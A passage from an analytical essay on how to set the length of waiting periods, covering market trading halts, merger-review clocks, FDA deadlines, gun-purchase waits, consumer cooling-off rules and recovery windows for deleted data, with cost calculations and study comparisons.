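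Since October 2020, CME has reopened trading in futures on the main share indexes after 10 minutes, five minutes before the shares themselves. (A future is a contract to buy or sell at a set price on a later date.) Investors can then see a futures price before they decide what to do with their shares. The MWCB Working Group described this as a way to improve price discovery, and it gives investors some of the benefit of a shorter halt without shortening the halt in shares.

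### Pauses of seconds and microseconds

During the flash crash of 2010, more than 300 securities traded at prices at least 60% lower than moments before, according to *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*. CME's computers paused trading in its main S&P 500 future for five seconds. CME Group told Congress that month that the future had stopped falling when the pause began, and had reached its low before the stock market did. CME was defending its own market, and one pause is little evidence, but it suggests that five seconds could be enough to stop a fall. The cause was a temporary shortage of buy orders, which trading programs can supply in seconds, though people could have done nothing useful in that time.

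In June 2010, exchanges added a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved by 10% within five minutes. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, wanted it to "provide time for buyers and sellers to trade at rational prices", as quoted in the SEC Historical Society's *Fine Tuning*. Under its replacement, which the SEC approved in 2012, traders have 15 seconds to bring a share's price back after it hits a limit, and a five-minute pause begins if they fail. This leaves time for trading programs to correct the price before people step in. Such pauses are far more common than market-wide halts. In March 2020, more than 28% of shares listed on the two big exchanges had at least one, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* (2020).

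The shortest deliberate delay in the stock market is at IEX, an American exchange that holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. It sends them through a coil of optical fibre about 38 miles long. Many orders at IEX are priced to follow the best prices on other exchanges. Without the delay, a trader with a faster connection could learn of a price change first and trade with IEX's customers at the old price. The delay gives IEX's computer time to receive the new price and update its orders before the fast trader's order arrives.

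IEX made its delay slightly longer than the time price updates take to arrive from other exchanges. The rule that the delay P should be longer than D + R works almost perfectly here, because D, the travel time of a signal, and R, the time a computer takes to change a price, are both short and nearly constant. A delay of 100 microseconds would protect nobody, and one of 10 milliseconds would protect customers hardly any better than the one IEX chose. The delay can't stop a trader who predicts a price change before it happens.

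| Delay | Length | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| IEX's delay | 350 microseconds | The exchange's own computer |
| CME's futures pause in 2010 | 5 seconds | Trading programs |
| First stage for a single share | 15 seconds | Trading programs |
| Pause for a single share | 5 minutes | People who follow that company |
| Market-wide halt since 2012 | 15 minutes | Fund managers and brokers everywhere |
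| Market-wide halts of 1988 | 1 to 2 hours | The same people, plus banks and clearing houses checking credit |

The market-wide halt is about 2.6 million times as long as IEX's delay, although both protect people from trading at bad prices. The difference comes almost entirely from who has to respond. The amount of money at stake doesn't explain it, because the five-second pause applied to one of the most heavily traded contracts in the world.

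### Halts at three in the morning

The coordinated halts don't apply outside regular US trading hours. In March 2020, CME didn't let S&P 500 futures fall more than 5% overnight, so trading at lower prices stopped while a fund that tracks the same index kept trading. According to the trading firm Optiver, the two prices drifted more than 2% apart and trading volume fell by almost 90% (*Market-wide circuit breakers*). CME has since widened the overnight limit to 7%. Optiver wants coordinated halts, followed by a reopening, to apply overnight too. It earns more when markets stay open, but its complaint is reasonable, because a limit that freezes one market and not the other makes the price uncertain.

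The length of a halt has become a more pressing question since Nasdaq announced plans in 2025 to trade around the clock on weekdays and the New York Stock Exchange's owner sought much longer hours for one of its exchanges. A 15-minute halt works at 11 a.m. in New York because most of the people who might buy are at their desks. At 3 a.m. many of them are asleep, and an American pension fund would need about six hours to respond. A 15-minute halt at that hour would mostly give time to trading programs, which need only a few seconds. A halt that lasted until morning would give the pension fund time to respond, but it would also lock in investors in Asia, who are awake and may need to sell.

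## Waiting periods that a reviewer can extend

A wait of one fixed length is usually too long for harmless cases and too short for difficult ones. An extendable delay is short by default, and a reviewer can lengthen it for a particular case. Suppose the default is 30 days and reviewers hold 2% of cases for another 330 days. The average wait is 30 + 0.02 × 330 = 36.6 days. A fixed wait long enough for the hardest cases would delay every case by 360 days.

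American merger review comes close to these numbers. Companies reported 2,006 deals to the government in the year to September 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Officials could extend the wait for 1,944 of them and did so for 41, or 2.1%. Major investigations have averaged 10.1 months, or about 307 days, so far in 2026, according to *DAMITT Q3 2026* (2026) by Dechert, a law firm that tracks these reviews. The average wait across all deals is therefore about 36 days.

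Dechert counts from the day companies announce a deal, which is usually before they file, and it tracks only some of the extended reviews. But this hardly affects the average, which would be about 35 days if extended reviews took eight months and 37 if they took twelve.

The average doesn't show how much the chance of an extension varied with deal size. Officials extended the wait for 4 of the 19 deals worth over $10 billion, but for only 4 of the 347 worth less than $200 million.

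### How good the flag has to be

A short default is safe only if reviewers spot most of the bad cases before it ends. For the payment company, the best single delay is 16.9 hours, at a cost of about $2,290 per change. Suppose a quick check on arrival flags 5% of changes as suspicious, and these include 80% of the wrong ones. The formula for the best delay gives 33.5 hours for flagged changes and 7.5 hours for the rest. The average wait falls to 8.8 hours and the cost to about $1,480 per change.

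If the company keeps those two lengths but has misjudged the check, the cost changes a lot:

| Share of wrong changes that the check flags | Expected cost per change |
|---|---|
| 95% | $1,060 |
| 80% | $1,480 |
| 51% | $2,290 |
| 5% (no better than chance) | $3,590 |

Using two waiting periods works better than using one only if the check flags about half or more of the wrong changes. As with the detection curve, the share of the loss matters more than the share of the changes.

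### Thirty days and a second request

The American rules come from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which applies to deals above a certain size ($126.4 million for most of 2025). A review has up to four steps:

1. Both companies file and then wait 30 days. The wait is 15 days if the buyer is offering cash directly to shareholders (a cash tender offer) or buying from a bankrupt company.
2. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department can end the wait early, let it run out, or send a "second request" for more documents and data.
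3. A second request stops the clock until both companies have substantially complied. The clock then runs for another 30 days, or 10 for cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales.
4. If the agency takes no action by the end, the companies may complete the deal.

If the agency does nothing, the companies can merge when the waiting period expires, but it can't expire until they hand over what the agency asked for. Baer (1996), then the head of the FTC's competition bureau, thought this was why merging companies cooperated much better than companies that had already merged.

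A buyer can also withdraw its filing and refile within two business days without paying a second fee. This gives officials another 30 days to settle their doubts, so the companies may avoid a second request by waiting 60 days in total.

Early termination used to make the default wait much shorter for harmless deals. In the 2019 fiscal year, the agencies ended the wait early for 1,107 deals, more than half of those they could have investigated. They stopped doing this in early 2021, granted eight requests in the three fiscal years from 2022 to 2024, and granted 265 in 2025. Harmless deals therefore waited longer for several years, although the legal waiting period was still 30 days.

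### Why 30 days

Before 1976, companies often merged before the government could react. Baer's main example is El Paso Natural Gas, which bought a potential rival. The government took seven years to win in the Supreme Court and another ten to separate the companies, while El Paso earned an estimated $10 million a year from the purchase. Congress found that the average case brought after a merger took five to six years. The economist Kenneth Elzinga judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases he studied. The FTC had set up its own notification scheme in 1969, but couldn't make companies wait.

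These are good reasons to wait before an action so hard to undo, but they would support 20 days or 60 just as well as 30. The rules for cash offers are better evidence of how Congress chose the length. A House bill printed that August in the Congressional Record (1976) set 30 days for most deals and 21 for cash tender offers. The final law kept the 30 and cut the 21 to 15. A long wait harms a cash bidder more, because it gives rivals time to bid and the target time to resist. George Cary, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in 1996 that the 15-day period showed Congress didn't want the law to influence who won such contests.

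Congress also expected far fewer cases. Supporters of the law spoke of about 150 notifications a year, according to Howell's *Why premerger review needed reform, and still does*, and there are now 13 times as many. But the agencies opened an initial investigation into only 189 deals in 2025, so the number that gets close attention is near the original estimate. The 30 days mostly have to be long enough for the agencies to pick out those 189 and decide which 41 need more time.

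The agencies have tried to improve that first check without lengthening it. From February 2025, a new form required companies to describe their markets and the deal in more detail at the start. A federal court struck the form down a year later, and the FTC has appealed.

### How the extension grew

Extended reviews have become much longer even though the final 30-day period hasn't changed in over 20 years. By the law firm Akin's count, reported in Mondaq's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement*, the average regularly fell below eight months before 2015, exceeded 12 months for most of 2025 and dropped to 9.9 months in the first half of 2026. Reviews that ended without a public statement averaged 8.2 months in that half-year, so averages based on announced outcomes are probably somewhat high. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) also found a record of 12.3 months in 2025. One investigation that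 ended that year had lasted over 23 months.

Reviewers don't seem to have extended more often, as they might be expected to if they fear blame for a missed case but not for a slow one. They sent second requests in 3.0% of eligible deals in 2016 and 2.1% in 2025, and never in more than 3.0% in between. Any extra caution shows up in the length of the extensions. Some of the extra months may reflect harder cases, since deals also got bigger, with the share worth at least $1 billion rising from 13.5% to 31.8%.

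Much of the length is negotiated. Mondaq's *DOJ's New “expedited Consideration” Merger Review Framework* describes a model agreement that the Justice Department published in July 2026. The companies first hand over only the documents most likely to settle the matter, and within 35 days the department says whether it will close the case, narrow its request or demand everything. In return, the companies must wait 60 days after complying, instead of 30, if the department demands everything.

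A company with a harmless deal could save months this way, but one that fails to persuade the department loses time and has agreed to a longer wait. Mondaq's *The Antitrust Division's Return To Targeted Second Requests* notes that similar reforms since 2006 changed little in practice.

### Europe's clock and the months before it starts

The European Commission's limits look stricter, although it can pause them when companies don't supply information it has demanded. Phase I lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer remedies such as selling a factory. Phase II, for mergers that raise serious doubts, adds 90 working days. That rises to 105 if the companies offer remedies late, and to at most 125 with extensions that they request or accept. If the Commission misses a deadline, the law treats the merger as approved.

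Most cases are quick. The Commission received 384 notifications in 2025 and cleared 97% of cases without remedies, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*.

Difficult merger reviews take far longer than the limits suggest. The nine Phase I cases that ended with remedies in 2025 took an average of 11.9 months from announcement to decision, although the limit for such cases is 35 working days, or seven weeks. The companies spent about ten of those months in talks with the Commission before formally filing. The two Phase II cases averaged 15.5 months, including 8.4 before filing. The formal review took the other 7.1 months, compared with a basic limit of just over five months for both phases combined, and the Commission paused the deadline in both cases.

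A strict limit therefore moved much of the work to a period that has no limit. The Commission gets the time it needs and the companies avoid a formal Phase II, but outsiders can't tell from the rules how long a difficult merger will take. The talks can take less than ten months. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) describes two remedy cases, each involving a single, well-defined sale, that finished in about 7.8 months, with filings roughly five months after signing.

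### Approving drugs just before the deadline

A deadline may also affect what reviewers decide. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to act on applications within a set time. The goal was originally six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others, and the twelve-month goal was later shortened to ten.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals then bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

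| Later problem | Odds, relative to other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer dropped at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs run into such trouble. FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion in a letter to the same journal. Reviewers probably take longest over doubtful drugs, so some drugs approved near the deadline might have caused problems no matter when the FDA approved them. The bunching shows fairly clearly that deadlines change when officials decide, but the study can't fully separate the effect of rushed decisions from that of harder cases.

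A later paper by Carpenter and others, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. It suggested that deadlines cause these problems by compressing the last stage of deliberation. If that is right, a reviewer who can extend the deadline on a difficult case is better placed than one who must decide by a fixed day, as long as extending doesn't count against her.

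### Lido's protest vote

A waiting period can be extended without an official's approval. Lido stakes users' ether (locks it up to help run Ethereum) and gives them a token called stETH in return. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on changes to the system, so a bad vote could cost stETH holders their money without their having any say.

Lido's "dual governance", which it launched in 2025, lets them lengthen the wait. An approved change normally waits a few days. Holders who object can lock their stETH in a contract, and once they have locked 1% of all the ether staked through Lido, the code holds back changes for at least five days. The wait then grows in proportion to the protest, up to 45 days at 10%. For a protest of s per cent between those limits, the length in days is

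T = 5 + 40(s − 1)/9

A protest of 2% delays a change by about 9 days, and one of 5% by about 23. If more than 10% is still locked after 45 days, the code starts a "rage quit", which turns the protesters' tokens back into ether and stops any change from taking effect until they have been able to withdraw it.

This is a more gradual version of Buterin's idea that one council member could extend a rollup's challenge window. The delay grows with the number of people who want to leave, since more people need more time for an orderly exit. Protesters also have to tie up their own money, which discourages frivolous objections.

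One holder with slightly more than 1% can stall changes to Lido for days and get the tokens back afterwards. Scattered small holders, however, may struggle to reach 1%, especially if they have pledged their stETH as collateral elsewhere, and they have to notice the bad change within the first few days. The protest also holds up every pending change, including an urgent repair that the protesters would welcome.

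### Delay as a weapon

People can also use an extension to stop an action that they couldn't defeat on its merits. ACT's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), from a technology industry group, argues that months or years of added delay can prevent innovation, not just slow it. The group has an interest in faster reviews, but its claim is plausible because financing can expire and key staff can leave while a deal waits.

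Recent American merger reviews don't show that delay alone leads companies to abandon deals. Reviews took longer in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of major deals that companies abandoned under investigation fell from nine to one. The agencies had become more willing to settle, which probably mattered more than an extra month of waiting.

Competitors can set off an extension too. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Chancery invalidates buyer termination and orders specific performance* describes a deal that both sides thought carried little antitrust risk. A competitor of the target, whose own talks with the buyer had just ended, complained to the FTC. The agency developed a new theory of harm and sent a second request, which extended the waiting period. The buyer then tried to abandon the purchase, but the court ordered it to keep seeking approval. A rival's complaint can be accurate, so an agency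 shouldn't ignore it, but the rival gains from the wait even if the agency finds nothing wrong.

Reviewers can also fail to flag bad cases because the companies under review supply much of the evidence. In January 2025 the Justice Department accused the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents in its merger filings, and sometimes of not filing at all. That case is still in court. In the same fiscal year, companies made 31 late filings for deals they had already completed. Deals below the size threshold skip the waiting period entirely. The government can still sue if one of these mergers proves harmful, but it then has the same problem it had with El Paso, which is separating two companies that have already combined.

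## Waiting periods for gun buyers and cooling-off periods for consumers

Several American states make a gun buyer wait some days between paying for a gun and taking it home. One purpose of the wait is to give the buyer time to reflect, since someone who buys a gun in a rage or in despair may no longer want to use it a week later. To serve that purpose, the wait has to outlast the buyer's impulse, rather than the time needed to detect a problem and react to it.

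The cost formula still applies if F(T) is the share of dangerous impulses that have passed by time T. Some impulses never pass, however long the wait, much like the payment company's hidden errors. Griffin Edwards and colleagues found no consistent effect of waiting periods on homicides. According to a Medical Xpress (2018) report on their work, people tend to plan mass shootings for longer than typical homicides.

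Programs don't get angry, so this evidence can't show how long to delay a queue of automated changes. Even if seven days were ideal for gun buyers, that wouldn't tell a company how quickly its staff find a bad setting. The evidence is relevant when a person's hasty order starts the action, as with the annoyed user who wants a shared project deleted. Even then, annoyance probably doesn't pass at the same speed as a suicidal crisis.

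### Five days for the police

Many waiting periods also give officials time to check the buyer. The best-known length comes from the Brady Act, a federal law that took effect in February 1994 and gave local police chiefs up to five business days to check anyone buying a handgun. According to Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025), 23 states and Washington, D.C., already had their own waiting periods in 1992.

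The Supreme Court struck down the duty on police chiefs in 1997, and a national computer system took over the checks in November 1998. According to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, a check now normally takes minutes, and if it isn't finished after three business days, the sale goes ahead by default. Federal law dropped the five-day wait once checks became fast. That makes sense for a delay meant to catch ineligible buyers, but faster checks don't replace the time a buyer may need to calm down.

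State waiting periods for buying a gun range from 3 to 14 days, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. In January 2024, six states and Washington, D.C., required one for all gun buyers, and four more states required one for certain types of gun.

### What happened when states added a wait

Researchers usually compare the change in deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change over the same years in states that didn't. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) did this for 1970 to 2014, when 44 states had a waiting period at some time (The Verge Today, 2017). Their estimate is equivalent to 22 to 35 fewer gun suicides a year in the average state, according to *Achieving health equity in US suicides*.

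Later studies used different data or methods:

- Edwards and colleagues studied the years 1990 to 2013.
- Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law five or more years after each took effect.
- Arnold and Priestley (2025), whose study ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises, also used each county's distance from the nearest state without a wait.
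- Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, compared counties over six decades, from 1959 to 2019.
- *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026) reports a study in the journal JAMA Network Open that looked at several state laws.

| Study | Gun suicides | Gun homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 7 to 11% fewer | 17% fewer |
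| Edwards and colleagues | 2 to 7% fewer | No consistent effect |
| Schell and colleagues | 2% fewer, very uncertain | 1% fewer, very uncertain |
| Arnold and Priestley | About 5% fewer | – |
| Hadah and colleagues | 12% fewer | – |
| JAMA Network Open study | 13% fewer | – |

All six suicide estimates agree in direction, though they vary a lot in size. The homicide estimates conflict, and the 17% figure is an outlier. Schell and colleagues put the probability that waiting periods reduce gun deaths at 53% for homicides and 71% for suicides. They also estimate a 5% fall in total gun deaths, which is hard to reconcile with their estimated falls of 2% and 1% in the two categories that make up nearly all of those deaths. This mismatch suggests that the individual estimates are rough.

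The research organisation RAND has reviewed studies of gun laws for a decade. Its final scheduled edition, released in January 2026, draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first (RAND, 2026). RAND rates the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as "moderate", and the evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides as "limited", one grade lower (Napoletano, 2026). It is odd that the evidence is stronger for total homicides than for gun homicides, because a wait for guns should affect gun homicides first.

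RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) already gave the same two moderate ratings. These are firmer than the findings of a 2005 review of seven studies, which could not determine whether waiting periods work, according to Public Health Law Research. RAND's ratings reflect its confidence that an effect exists, not the size of the effect. Smart and Morral, who helped produce the cautious 2024 estimates, also direct the RAND project.

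### Doubts about the comparisons

States with strict gun laws tend to have fewer guns to begin with, so simply comparing strict and lax states is a poor way to measure the laws' effects. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* explains that RAND therefore counts only studies that follow states before and after a change in the law. Those studies have problems too, because states often pass several gun laws together, and a state with no official waiting period may still have a licensing process that takes weeks.

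Hadah and colleagues discuss these problems. They also found that when states repealed a waiting period, gun suicides rose by 4.5%, but suicides by other means rose by 12.6%. Letting people collect a gun sooner can't plausibly explain the second figure, so something else was probably raising suicides in those states at the same time. The main estimate isn't very stable either. In an earlier draft, Compta and Hadah (2025) estimated that gun suicides fell overall by 0.5 per 100,000 people, which was not statistically significant, while the published estimate is a significant fall of 0.92.

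Another objection is that a waiting period delays access only to the new gun. Someone who already has one at home can reach it at any time, so most of the benefit should come from first-time buyers. Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023) found the effects concentrated among younger people, which fits that expectation well. Hadah and colleagues found their largest effects among white people and people over 55, though the estimate for people over 55 wasn't statistically significant. White people are more likely to own a gun already, so the result for them is harder to explain. Hadah and colleagues suggest that some owners buy another gun during a crisis, but say these estimates should be treated with caution.

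Buyers can also avoid the wait by going to a state without one. Arnold and Priestley found the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from such a state. The install command that skips a package cooldown creates the same problem, but here the person avoiding the delay may be the one it was meant to protect.

### Three days, seven or ten?

No study reliably separates the effects of one-, three-, seven- and ten-day waits. Nearly all the evidence comes from comparing some wait with none. Hadah and colleagues say they were the first to study the length of the wait, although Macapagal (2023), a working paper, also set out to test it.

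Their model relates gun suicides to the number of days a buyer has to wait. Each extra day goes with 0.063 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 people, or 0.74%. This is significant only at the 10% level, and they call the result "suggestive". It has at least three weaknesses:

- It fits a straight line, so by construction the tenth day does as much good as the first. If impulses fade the way staff notice errors in the payment queue, the first day should do much more.
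- At 0.74% a day, a wait would have to last about 16 days to produce the 12% fall that the same study finds for having any wait. No state wait is that long. Either the early days matter more than the line allows, or the two methods don't agree.
- For white people the estimate is 25.6% a day, which would mean that a four-day wait eliminates gun suicide in that group. That can't be right, and it makes the overall figure harder to trust.

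Hadah and colleagues value a life at $13.7 million, so the overall figure implies that one extra day of waiting would be worth about $8.60 a year per resident. If there is one gun purchase a year for every 20 residents, the extra day is worth about $170 per purchase. Lengthening the wait is then worthwhile if a typical buyer would accept less than that to wait another day. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about $370 per purchase to slightly below zero. That range is too wide to choose between three days and seven without a better estimate.

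*Trends and Disparities* reports that a wait of 2 to 7 days is most effective, but the paper is about injuries and takes that claim from another source. Wisconsin offers a cleaner test of one length because it repealed its 48-hour wait for handguns in June 2015. Oliphant (2022) found that suicide rates rose afterwards. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* uses the same repeal to test a statistical method, comparing Wisconsin with eight states that kept their waits. The repeal provides evidence only on a two-day wait compared with no wait, and only in one state.

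Changes to the length of existing waits would be more informative, if enough states made them without changing other laws. Records of individual buyers could also help researchers estimate how fast the danger fades, by showing how many suicides came one day, two days or a week after a buyer took a gun home. The LongSHOT project tracks handgun ownership among about 28.8 million adults in California, but the state's ten-day waiting period hides what would have happened in the first ten days, just as Azure's ten-minute wait hid the machines that would have recovered in the twelfth minute.

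### What the courts ask

American courts are deciding whether states may impose waiting periods for gun buyers, and their test doesn't involve the evidence on deaths. Since the Supreme Court's 2022 *Bruen* decision, a court asks first whether the Second Amendment covers the conduct, and then whether the law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Street sets out both steps in *The U.S. Fifth Circuit Holds Federal Interstate Handgun Purchase Bans Are Unconstitutional*.

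New Mexico introduced a seven-day wait in May 2024. It exempted people with concealed carry permits, which is sensible if most of them already own a gun. In August 2025 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, found the law probably unconstitutional, writing that cooling-off periods don't fit any historically grounded exception. *Waiting Periods Ruled Unconstitutional* (Huffman, 2026) quotes the opinion but misdates it by a year.

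A district judge then ruled against the state in August 2026, but his order applied only to the two people who had sued. The governor's office said the law stayed in force for everyone else and that it would almost certainly appeal (KANW's *Federal judge rules against New Mexico’s 7-day waiting period for gun purchases* (2026)). In November, Cam Edwards wrote on a gun-rights site that a federal court had halted the waiting period (*New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* (2026)). Colorado, which is in the same circuit, was defending its three-day wait in court in August (Knighton's *Colorado Makes Arguments Defending Waiting Period in Court* (2026)).

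The Fifth Circuit, by contrast, has upheld a wait of up to ten business days for a background check. In September 2026 it distinguished that delay, which ends by itself, from an outright ban. A seven-day wait for reflection has therefore done worse in court than a longer wait for checking, though the cases come from different courts. If the Tenth Circuit's reasoning stands, a three-day wait for reflection may be struck down too.

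### Three days to cancel a doorstep sale

If the buyer does nothing, a gun waiting period ends without a sale, but a consumer cooling-off period ends with the sale still in force. A gun buyer who loses interest during the wait can simply not go back to the shop. A householder who signs for an expensive vacuum cleaner has to pay for it unless they cancel, so the rule helps only people who take the trouble to do so.

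The US Federal Trade Commission adopted its Cooling-Off Rule in 1972, mainly to deal with high-pressure door-to-door salesmen. A buyer can cancel until midnight on the third business day after the sale. The rule covers sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home and $130 or more at temporary places such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds. A buyer who needs help in a genuine emergency can waive the right in writing. This exemption is reasonable because a repair such as fixing a burst pipe can't wait until the cancellation period is over.

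The three days were probably borrowed from the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which gave borrowers three business days to cancel a loan secured by their home. The length makes some practical sense, because Saturdays count but Sundays and federal holidays don't, so every cancellation period includes at least two weekdays on which the buyer can ask for advice and post a letter. LongForWisdom made a similar argument for a 72-hour delay at MakerDAO. This is a good reason not to choose one day, but it doesn't show that three days are better than five.

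### Fourteen days in Europe

European Union law gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from most purchases made online, by phone or at the door. For goods, the period starts when they arrive, so buyers have time both to reconsider and to inspect the product, which online shoppers can't do before ordering.

A 2011 EU directive set a single 14-day withdrawal period to make the rules uniform across member countries. Earlier EU laws had set minimums of seven days for doorstep sales and seven working days for distance sales, and member countries had chosen different lengths above them. The wish for uniformity doesn't explain why the period is 14 days rather than some other length. If a seller doesn't tell the buyer about the right to withdraw, the period is extended by up to 12 months.

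Since 19 June 2026, companies that sell through a website or app have also had to provide a clearly labelled online withdrawal function throughout the withdrawal period. The buyer uses it to submit and confirm the withdrawal, and the company must acknowledge receipt. The period is still 14 days, but withdrawing is easier.

### When hardly anyone cancels

The law professor Jeff Sovern found in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) that very few American buyers use their right to cancel, and he calls the protection "illusory" in the subtitle. This suggests that the rule fails. Buyers may not read the notice, may forget the deadline, or may be embarrassed to back out. Three days may also be too short if people regret a purchase only when the first monthly payment is due.

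But a low number of cancellations could also mean that the rule works. A salesman who bullies people into signing gains little if they can cancel the next morning, so he may stop. Suppose he would make 100 regretted sales a year without the rule, and two buyers a year cancel once it is in force. If he carries on as before, the rule has prevented two regretted sales a year. If he becomes more honest and makes only 20 regretted sales, it has prevented 82.

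The same ambiguity affects any delay that people know about in advance, including a challenge window that nobody uses. To judge its effect, one has to estimate what would have happened without the delay, not just count the objections.

Europe's new withdrawal function is a partial test of whether inconvenience keeps buyers from cancelling. If withdrawals rise sharply while the period stays at 14 days, inconvenience was holding buyers back, and the old figures understated how many wanted to cancel. If they don't rise, the remaining explanations are that buyers have few regrets, don't know their rights, or deal with sellers who already behave well. The American price limits could help distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could compare complaints about $120 sales at hotel events, which the American rule doesn't cover, with complaints about $140 sales, which it does. Sellers who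 priced their goods just under the limit would spoil the comparison, though their pricing would also show that the rule matters to them.

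## Undo windows and recovery periods for deleted data

Much software uses recoverable deletion, in which a file disappears from its folder immediately but the system keeps a copy for some weeks before destroying it. A doorstep sale works similarly, since it takes effect at once and the buyer then has three days to reverse it. Undo-send instead delays the action itself, with the mail program holding an outgoing message for a few seconds before sending it.

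A mail program that held every message for a day would be almost useless for making same-day plans. But a deleted file can stay in the trash for a month without holding anyone up, because it leaves its folder immediately and hardly anyone is in a hurry for the copy to be destroyed. In the cost formula, c shrinks to the price of storage plus the risk that somebody steals or misuses data that should be gone.

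Recoverable deletion also exposes errors that people would miss in a queue of pending deletions. A file that the payroll program needs looks harmless in the queue, but once it is deleted, the program fails and staff can restore the file. This works only for actions the system can undo. A mail program can't retrieve a message from someone else's inbox, so it has to delay sending it.

### Seconds for a message

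Gmail introduced undo-send in 2009 as an experiment with a five-second wait, and users can now choose 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Google doesn't seem to have explained publicly how it chose these lengths. They suit mistakes that the sender notices as she presses the button, such as a wrong name in the address line or a missing attachment. They don't help with mistakes she discovers from the reply, but a delay long enough to catch those would make email too slow for other uses.

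Messaging apps deliver messages immediately and let the sender delete them afterwards. WhatsApp allowed seven minutes for this in 2017, a little over an hour from 2018 and a little over two days from 2022. Telegram dropped its 48-hour limit in 2019. Longer windows help less than their length suggests, because deleting a message helps most if nobody has read it. If people read messages at a constant rate, after an hour on average, a sender who notices a mistake after seven minutes has an 89% chance of deleting the message before it is read. The chance falls to 32% after 68 minutes and to almost zero after a day.

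While testing its unsend feature in 2022, Apple cut the window from 15 minutes to two. A lawyer who represents abuse survivors had warned that people could send threats and then remove them. It's unclear whether her warning prompted the change, but unsending can harm recipients, who may need the messages as evidence.

### Thirty days for a file

Nobody rereads a deleted file, so a mistaken deletion usually comes to light when somebody next needs it. Suppose people need a certain kind of file at random, about once a month on average. The detection curve is then the payment company's curve with days in place of hours, F(T) = 1 − e^(−T/30):

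| Time in the trash | Mistaken deletions noticed in time |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 21% |
| 30 days | 63% |
| 60 days | 86% |
| 90 days | 95% |
| 180 days | 99.8% |

The common 30-day trash folder therefore loses more than a third of these files for good. Microsoft's SharePoint, which many companies use for shared documents, keeps deleted items for 93 days and would lose about 5% of them.

To choose a length, a company also needs prices. Say one deletion in 100 is a mistake and a lost file costs $500 to recreate, so pL is $5. If the file takes up a gigabyte, storing it costs about two cents a month. The formula for the best delay gives

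T* = 30 × ln(5 ÷ 30 ÷ 0.00067), or about 166 days

If the kept copy also has a 1% chance of leaking each year, the best period falls to 117 days when a leak would do $100 of harm and to 53 days when it would do $1,000. As the potential harm grows, the privacy risk soon matters far more than the storage bill, so a company should probably keep deleted holiday rotas longer than deleted medical records.

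Many files are needed less often than the assumed once a month. If half of them are needed once a year on average, owners will notice only 36% of mistaken deletions before a 30-day trash empties, and 58% before a 90-day one does. A tax folder that is opened each April and deleted soon afterward needs a recovery period of almost a year. Emailing the owner about the deletion would be cheaper than keeping everything for a year, and she could notice the mistake before she needed the file.

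Companies rarely base the length of a recovery period on how long users take to realize they want their data back. Until October 2020, Google Drive kept files in the trash until the user emptied it. Google then began deleting them automatically after 30 days, partly for consistency with Gmail. Facebook is an exception. In 2018 it extended the period for cancelling an account deletion from 14 days to 30, explaining that it had seen people try to log in after the 14 days. Those attempts are direct evidence that some people regretted the deletion too late to cancel it, though others may have logged in out of habit.

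### Destroying an encryption key

Companies often encrypt their data and keep the key in a cloud service. Destroying the key makes every copy of the data unreadable, including the backups normally used to recover from a deletion. AWS makes customers wait between 7 and 30 days before it destroys a key, with 30 as the default.

An AWS encryption key stops working as soon as somebody schedules its deletion, so a program that still depends on it fails while the customer can still cancel. Customers can also set an alarm for any attempt to use the key during the waiting period. Both help customers notice a mistake sooner, but only if something tries to use the key before the period ends. A weekly report would reveal the mistake within seven days, while an archive that auditors open once a year probably wouldn't reveal it in 30 days. AWS advises customers who are unsure to disable the key instead,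 which they can reverse at any time.

### The duty to erase

The law limits how long a company may keep data that people have asked it to erase. The European Union's data protection regulation requires erasure "without undue delay" after a valid request. The company must tell the person within a month what it has done, and can take two more months for complex requests. California gives businesses 45 days, with one 45-day extension. A 90-day recovery period that suits monthly files would exceed the ordinary limit in both places.

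Backups make these duties harder to meet, because removing one person's data from an old copy of a whole database is slow and risky. Britain's regulator accepts that data may stay in backups until the normal schedule overwrites them, provided the company doesn't use it for anything else. Google tells users that complete deletion generally takes about two months, including up to a month in which data deleted by mistake can be recovered.

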